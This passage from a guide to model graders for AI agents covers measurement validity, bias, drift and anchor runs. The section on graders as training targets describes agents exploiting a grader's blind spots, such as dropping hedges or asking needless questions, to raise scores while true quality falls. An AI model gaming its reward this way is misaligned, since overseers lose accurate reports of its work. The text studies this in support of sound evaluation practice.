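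When the shop compares agents, the ranges can change which one it prefers. Suppose it compares the agent above with another that has a majority pass rate of 62% and a range of 58% to 66%. The first agent wins by majority vote, but the second wins if a run must satisfy every rater. A shop that mainly fears complaints might reasonably choose the second. If one agent is ahead under every rule the shop would consider, the split runs don't affect the choice, and only sampling uncertainty remains.

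The same approach works when a model grader has judged most of the runs. The evaluator applies the tuned correction from the previous section twice, once counting a labelled run as a pass only if all its raters passed it, and once counting it as a pass if any of them did. The evaluator must re-estimate the grader's weight each time, because the grader's verdicts may track one of these labels much more closely than the other.

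## Why a grader is an instrument and not the truth

To call a model grader an instrument is to say that its verdicts are readings of some property of a run, and that the readings can be wrong. The argument for this view has five premises:

1. A grader's verdict reports a property of the run and does not define it.
2. The verdict can change when the property hasn't.
3. The verdict can stay the same when the property has changed.
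4. The verdict can change when someone replaces the grader's model or rewords its prompt.
5. Human labels are readings too, so they can't simply take the grader's place as the truth.

If all five hold, a pass rate means little without an estimate of the grader's errors, and the evaluator must redo that estimate when conditions change.

When graders contradict each other, it is hard to deny that a verdict only measures the property being graded and does not define it. Jang and colleagues compared six models, which passed between 20% and 39% of the same 128 runs. If each verdict defined success, some of those runs would be both successes and failures. The distinction is less obvious for qualities such as tone, where people's opinions may determine the correct grade.

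### Reliability and validity

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, examine model graders using measurement theory, which social scientists developed for measuring abstract concepts. They draw on Adcock and Collier, who distinguish four levels between an idea and a number. In the refund case, these could be:

| Level | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people might mean by a term | An honest account of a refund |
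| Systematized concept: the definition the evaluator adopts | The final message gives the refund's status as the tool reported it, in words the customer is unlikely to misread |
| Measure: the procedure that produces scores | A particular model and prompt, with a rule for turning the answer into a pass or fail |
| Score | A pass on one run, or a 66% pass rate over 1,000 runs |

Errors can enter between any two levels. The shop may adopt a definition that leaves out something customers care about, the prompt may express the definition badly, or the model may misapply the prompt.

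Adcock and Collier associate random errors with reliability and systematic errors with validity. A grader is reliable if repeated measurements of the same run agree, and valid if its scores reflect the systematized concept. A grader that always accepts an agent's report of "issued" when the tool returned "pending" is reliable but invalid.

Taking several votes from the same judge helps only with random errors, but Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a judge mostly repeats its own mistakes. On one benchmark, the correlation between a judge's errors across repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges they tested and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges, so extra votes barely changed accuracy.

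Validity has several parts. Jacobs and Wallach, whose framework Chehbouni and colleagues adopt, list seven:

| Kind of validity | Question for the shop |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Do the criteria cover every part of an honest account? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measurements, such as human labels? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores also vary with something else, such as the length of the reply? |
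| Predictive | Do runs with low scores lead to more complaints? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what the shop already knows, for instance that the agent does worse without the refund policy? |
| Consequential | What happens when the shop acts on the scores? |

Comparing a grader with human raters tests only convergent validity. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that early studies of model graders relied mainly on this kind of evidence. A grader could agree well with human raters and still fail another test of validity, for instance because the grader and the raters both give longer replies higher scores.

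### Verdicts that change when the quality does not

The order of two answers shouldn't affect which one a grader picks as better. Yang and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of their eight main judges, changed its choice on 32% of pairs. MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge, still changed its choice on 14.7%. If one answer in each pair is better, a judge that changes its choice is right in only one order, so M2.7's accuracy averaged over both orders can't exceed about 93%. An evaluator can run the grader in both orders and treat contradictory choices as a tie.

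Length can also affect verdicts. When Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers, their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. However, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges that found almost no length bias in about 541,000 judgments. The size of the bias evidently depends on the judges and the test, so evaluators should measure it on their own runs. Advani found that graders also gave credit for confident closing language in agent runs, and graders may be lenient towards their own model family.

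Even trivial changes to the grader's prompt can matter. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They analysed the scores with a model from educational testing:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

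Here θ (theta) is the underlying quality of an answer, which is the same for all four versions of the prompt. Each version has its own a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, and its own b for each score k. An answer whose quality equals b has a 50% chance of scoring at least k.

Choi and colleagues then calculated how much the underlying quality varied among answers with the same score. They called a judge consistent if the standard deviation of this spread across prompt versions was at most 10% of its average. No judge met both this standard and a second one for reliability on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on 6 of the 14 text criteria and none of the 6 image criteria.

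More detailed instructions generally improved consistency on the one dataset where Choi and colleagues tried them. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some judges but made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria. Their measure doesn't show how many scores changed, and it is imprecise because they used only four versions of each prompt. An evaluator can test consistency more directly by rewording the prompt slightly and counting the verdicts that change.

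### Verdicts that stay the same when the quality changes

A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives stable readings, so stability alone is weak evidence that an instrument works. Chen and colleagues therefore measure both invariance and responsiveness. Invariance is how often a grader's verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the property being judged. Responsiveness is how often the verdict changes after an edit that changes the property. A grader that passes everything has an invariance of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has the opposite scores.

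Their experiment concerns whether scientific claims go further than the evidence. It worked as follows:

1. A model made one small edit to a sentence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from "some" to "all". Others made it more definite, for example by removing "may". A third group changed only the form of the sentence.
2. A model from another family checked that the facts stayed the same and that the edit was of the intended kind.
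3. Three people independently compared the two versions in each of 478 pairs, without knowing which was the original, and judged whether either claimed more than the evidence supported.
4. Seven graders from other model families scored the sentences. Chen and colleagues applied a cut-off to decide whether each verdict had changed, and compared the graders at cut-offs that gave each an invariance of at least 0.90.

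Human judgment matters in the third step because different models can miss the same kind of error. In an earlier design, a model had to confirm that each edit widened the claim. It rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim more definite, detecting the change but classifying it as unimportant.

Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time. The analysis included 246 edits that people confirmed as overstatements and 96 that they confirmed as harmless:

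| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | No | 8.4% |
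| Use a more formal style | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

On average, the graders changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the harmless edits (an invariance of 0.945) and 31.9% of the overstatements (a responsiveness of 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.093.

All seven graders responded more to wider scope than to greater certainty, although the difference was tiny for one. The average response was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for certainty, a gap of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.189). This matters for agents that turn "should reach you within five days" into "will reach you within five days", because removing a hedge was the edit that graders responded to least.

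Percent agreement with human labels can hide such a weakness if subtle overstatements are rare.

The experiment is good evidence that a stable grader can be unresponsive, but the figure of 0.319 may not apply elsewhere. It concerns one narrow subject, overstated scientific claims. Chen and colleagues planned to cover four domains but do not report separate results for each. All seven graders are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do much better. A grader may also have lowered its score without crossing the cut-off. The annotators could compare both versions directly, and the experiment did not measure how responsive people would be if they scored single sentences.

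The invariance figure is also limited because it excludes edits that lengthen a sentence. At first, the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. A filter removed most of these, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. Chen and colleagues also report in the abstract that telling a model to be accurate affects scope and certainty in opposite directions, but they state in the main text that they have not measured this.

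A grader also responds to some kinds of change more than others. In Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, the grader that checked every step caught all the planted faults but missed most of the invented promises in replies.

### Reliability coefficients that describe the test set

A reliability coefficient can look like a measure of the grader when it mostly reflects the runs. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed short science answers from known claims and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each answer against a list of ten. One common coefficient, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on such a list separate better answers from worse ones:

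KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total scores)

In the KR-20 formula, K is the number of items and p is the share of answers that pass each item. The judge's verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.5223 and the correct verdicts gave 0.5231, so the low value doesn't show that the judge is unreliable.

The coefficient depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and got values from 0.01, when the answers were equally good on average, to 0.68, when their quality varied widely. A team comparing similar agents could therefore get a much lower value than a team comparing good agents with bad ones, even if both use the same grader.

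Zhu makes a similar criticism of Choi and colleagues, who treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Their own results give the criticism some support, since all seven of their judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether chat replies were understandable. One likely explanation is that most of the replies were about equally understandable, which left little real difference to measure.

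Error rates measure the judge directly. On Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those items would be a good first step. The test covers one judge and artificial answers, and a program couldn't read the judge's output for 30 of the 210 answers. Counting those as errors would raise the error rate from 4.7% to 18.3%.

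### Replacing the grader's model

When a new model replaces the grader, an agent's score can change even if its work doesn't. Yang and colleagues studied such replacements with four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases, using four sets of human labels. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%. On another set, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). None of the MiniMax releases differed significantly in accuracy, in the statistical sense, from the one before it.

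But similar accuracy doesn't make graders interchangeable. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, not the scores an agent would receive. Two graders that are each right on 85% of runs can still disagree on 30% of them. In the extreme case, one wrongly passes 15% of runs and the other wrongly fails 15%, so their pass rates differ by 30 points. The gap is usually smaller, though it reached 10 points for one agent on *MM-ToolSandBox*.

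The grader can change even if its name stays the same. Chen and colleagues warn that services offering many models may send requests for the same model to different providers, some of which run compressed versions. They therefore used a single provider for each grader and discarded responses from any other.

The program that reads the grader's answer is part of the instrument too. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate, measured accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But their program treated an unreadable first-round answer as a vote for answer A, and it didn't save the original text. They therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

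### Human labels are readings too

Human labels can contain mistakes, and they may also measure something different from a grader's scores. Chehbouni and colleagues describe this problem in studies that use SummEval, a set of news summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. Later studies asked graders for a score from 1 to 3, a score up to 100, or a choice between two summaries, sometimes with a different definition of fluency. A low correlation with the human labels could therefore come from these differences rather than from poor grading.

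People's choices can also follow superficial features. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs on features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, the best program predicted 67.4% of people's choices between two answers, compared with 50% by chance. A grader could therefore match many human labels without understanding the answers. But letter sequences carry some information about content, so part of the program's accuracy may not come from superficial features.

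### If the grader is more accurate than the raters

Some graders may already be better at the task than the available raters, which is a serious objection to checking them against human labels. When Thakur and colleagues had another person review disputed labels, that person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original rater. On 200 technical answers, Yang and colleagues' best judge had a kappa of 0.620 with human labels, compared with 0.562 for people. That difference could easily be due to chance, and people were far ahead on PandaLM (0.920 against 0.753), but stronger models will probably produce more such cases.

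Tuning a grader to agree with weak raters can be harmful, because a grader that repeats their mistakes agrees with them more often than one that is always right.

The objection does show that ordinary human labels shouldn't be treated as the truth. But someone who claims that a grader is better than the raters needs evidence from a source that is more reliable than those labels and independent of the grader, such as a database query, planted faults, or careful expert review. The same source can be used to measure the grader's error rates.

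### If people's opinions define the quality

For some qualities, there may be no truth beyond people's opinions, and so no further standard to check those opinions against. If nearly all customers find a reply cold, a grader that calls it warm is wrong.

This is largely right about the customers, but less so about the people who supply the labels. Three hired raters are a small sample, perhaps from a different group, and they can misread a message or get tired. Their labels are still measurements of what customers think, even when customers disagree or consider more than one rating reasonable.

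The evaluator also has to decide which opinions count and for what purpose. If customers prefer longer replies, length belongs in a score for customer preference, but it may not belong in one for helpfulness. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the MT-Bench result reflects a real preference for length or a flaw in the labels, and an evaluator with only the votes couldn't tell either.

An evaluator can't say that most customers are wrong about whether a reply feels warm to them. But that doesn't make the grader's score the definition of warmth. Human labels matter more for qualities like warmth, because no database or expert can replace them.

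### If the verdict is a training target

Developers also train agents by rewarding the runs that a grader passes. During this training, success is whatever the grader rewards, so a critic could argue that the grader's errors don't matter.

A training algorithm optimizes a grader's scores even when they are wrong, but the errors matter to a developer who wants customers to get accurate answers. An agent can learn to exploit consistent errors, such as the lack of a penalty for needless questions in Acikgoz and colleagues' reward. If a grader seldom lowers the score for a missing hedge, training gives the agent little incentive to keep hedges in its answers.

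Training an agent can also make its grader less useful, even if the grader doesn't change. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 runs are bad, and the grader passes all the good runs but catches only 40 of the bad ones. If training eliminates only the kinds of failure that the grader catches, the reported pass rate rises from 96% to 100%, but the true rate is only 94%. The grader's specificity, the share of bad runs it catches, falls from 40% to zero. Developers should therefore estimate the grader's error rates again after training, using labels that weren't used in training.

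### Documenting the grader

*LLJ Cards*, where LLJ stands for "LLM as a judge", proposes a standard form for documenting graders. In it, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, set out 45 questions on five cards:

| Card | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Context | The task, the users of the results, and known risks |
| Evaluation criteria | What the evaluator wants to measure, how they chose and validated the criteria, and what the criteria miss |
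| Prototyping | The models and prompts they tried, tests of validity and reliability, changes to the criteria, and the reason for ending the tuning |
| Pipeline | The model's family, version, size, settings and date of access, the structure of the prompt, the cost, and how they calculate the score |
| Evaluation | Metrics, baselines, limitations, possible harm from wrong results, and plans to maintain or retire the system |

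The cards cover matters that error rates can't measure, such as whose values the criteria reflect. But their questions are broad. One topic is whether the evaluator tested validity, and no question is specifically about sensitivity or specificity, so someone could answer all 45 without disclosing that the grader misses half of all failures.

More specific proposals can fill this gap. Zhu asks evaluators to report wrong passes and wrong fails for each checklist item, and to give any reliability coefficient beside its value on correct labels. Yang and colleagues ask for the share of readable outputs, the rule for unreadable ones, and tests with reversed order and added padding. Besides its records of individual disagreements, the shop should keep a record of the grader itself:

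- the exact model version, provider and settings, with the date of each grading
- the full prompt, the version of the criteria, and the rules for reading the answer
- the human-labelled set, with how the evaluator chose the runs, who labelled them and when
- all four counts of passes and fails for each criterion and agent, with the error rates and their confidence intervals
- the grader's original outputs

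### Anchor runs and recalibration

Drift is a change in a grader's verdicts over time. To detect it, an evaluator can keep a fixed set of human-labelled "anchor runs", which nobody uses for tuning, and have the grader judge them again at regular intervals.

Suppose the shop uses the 200 labelled runs from the correction example as anchors. The original grader passed 132 of them. After an update to its model, it passes 144, because 15 verdicts changed from fail to pass and 3 from pass to fail. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The grader has almost certainly become more lenient.

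The human labels show whether this is an improvement. Suppose people passed 4 of the 15 runs that the grader now passes, and 1 of the 3 that it now fails:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's pass rate | 66% | 72% |
| Agreement with human labels | 82% | 79% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 92.5% |
| Specificity | 70% | 59% |

Agreement drops by only 3 points, but an agent whose work hasn't changed would score 6 points higher. The shop needs to use the new error rates in any correction.

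Some verdicts change even when the grader hasn't been updated. Chen and colleagues had their graders score the same sentences again at temperature 0, a setting meant to make outputs repeatable. Between 41% and 100% of the scores matched the earlier ones, depending on the grader. The shop should have the original grader judge the anchors twice to learn how many verdicts change without an update.

Small anchor sets can detect only large drifts. Even if every change is in the same direction, at least six verdicts must change to reach the usual 5% significance level. Six changes are a shift of 12 percentage points with 50 anchors, but 3 points with 200.

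The shop can also add edited pairs to test how the grader responds to changes. In a run where the refund tool returned "pending", one edit could change "has been requested" to "has been issued", while another could just reorder the sentences. People should confirm that only the first edit changes the correct verdict.

Anchor runs can't detect every problem, because the grader may judge them as well as before but do worse on new kinds of work:

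| What changed | Do the anchors reveal the effect? | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's model, prompt, settings or answer-reading program | Yes, if it affects enough anchors | Estimate the error rates again |
| The agent, its tasks or its customers | No | Have people label a fresh random sample of runs |
| A criterion or the shop's policy | Only after people relabel the anchors | Relabel the anchors, then run the grader again |
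| The raters' standards | Only if people relabel some anchors without seeing the old labels | Clarify the criterion and relabel the affected runs |

If the shop replaces its grader, it should regrade earlier agents' saved runs with the new one before comparing those agents with current ones. A provider may withdraw the old model, so the shop should grade the same recent runs with both graders while both are available.
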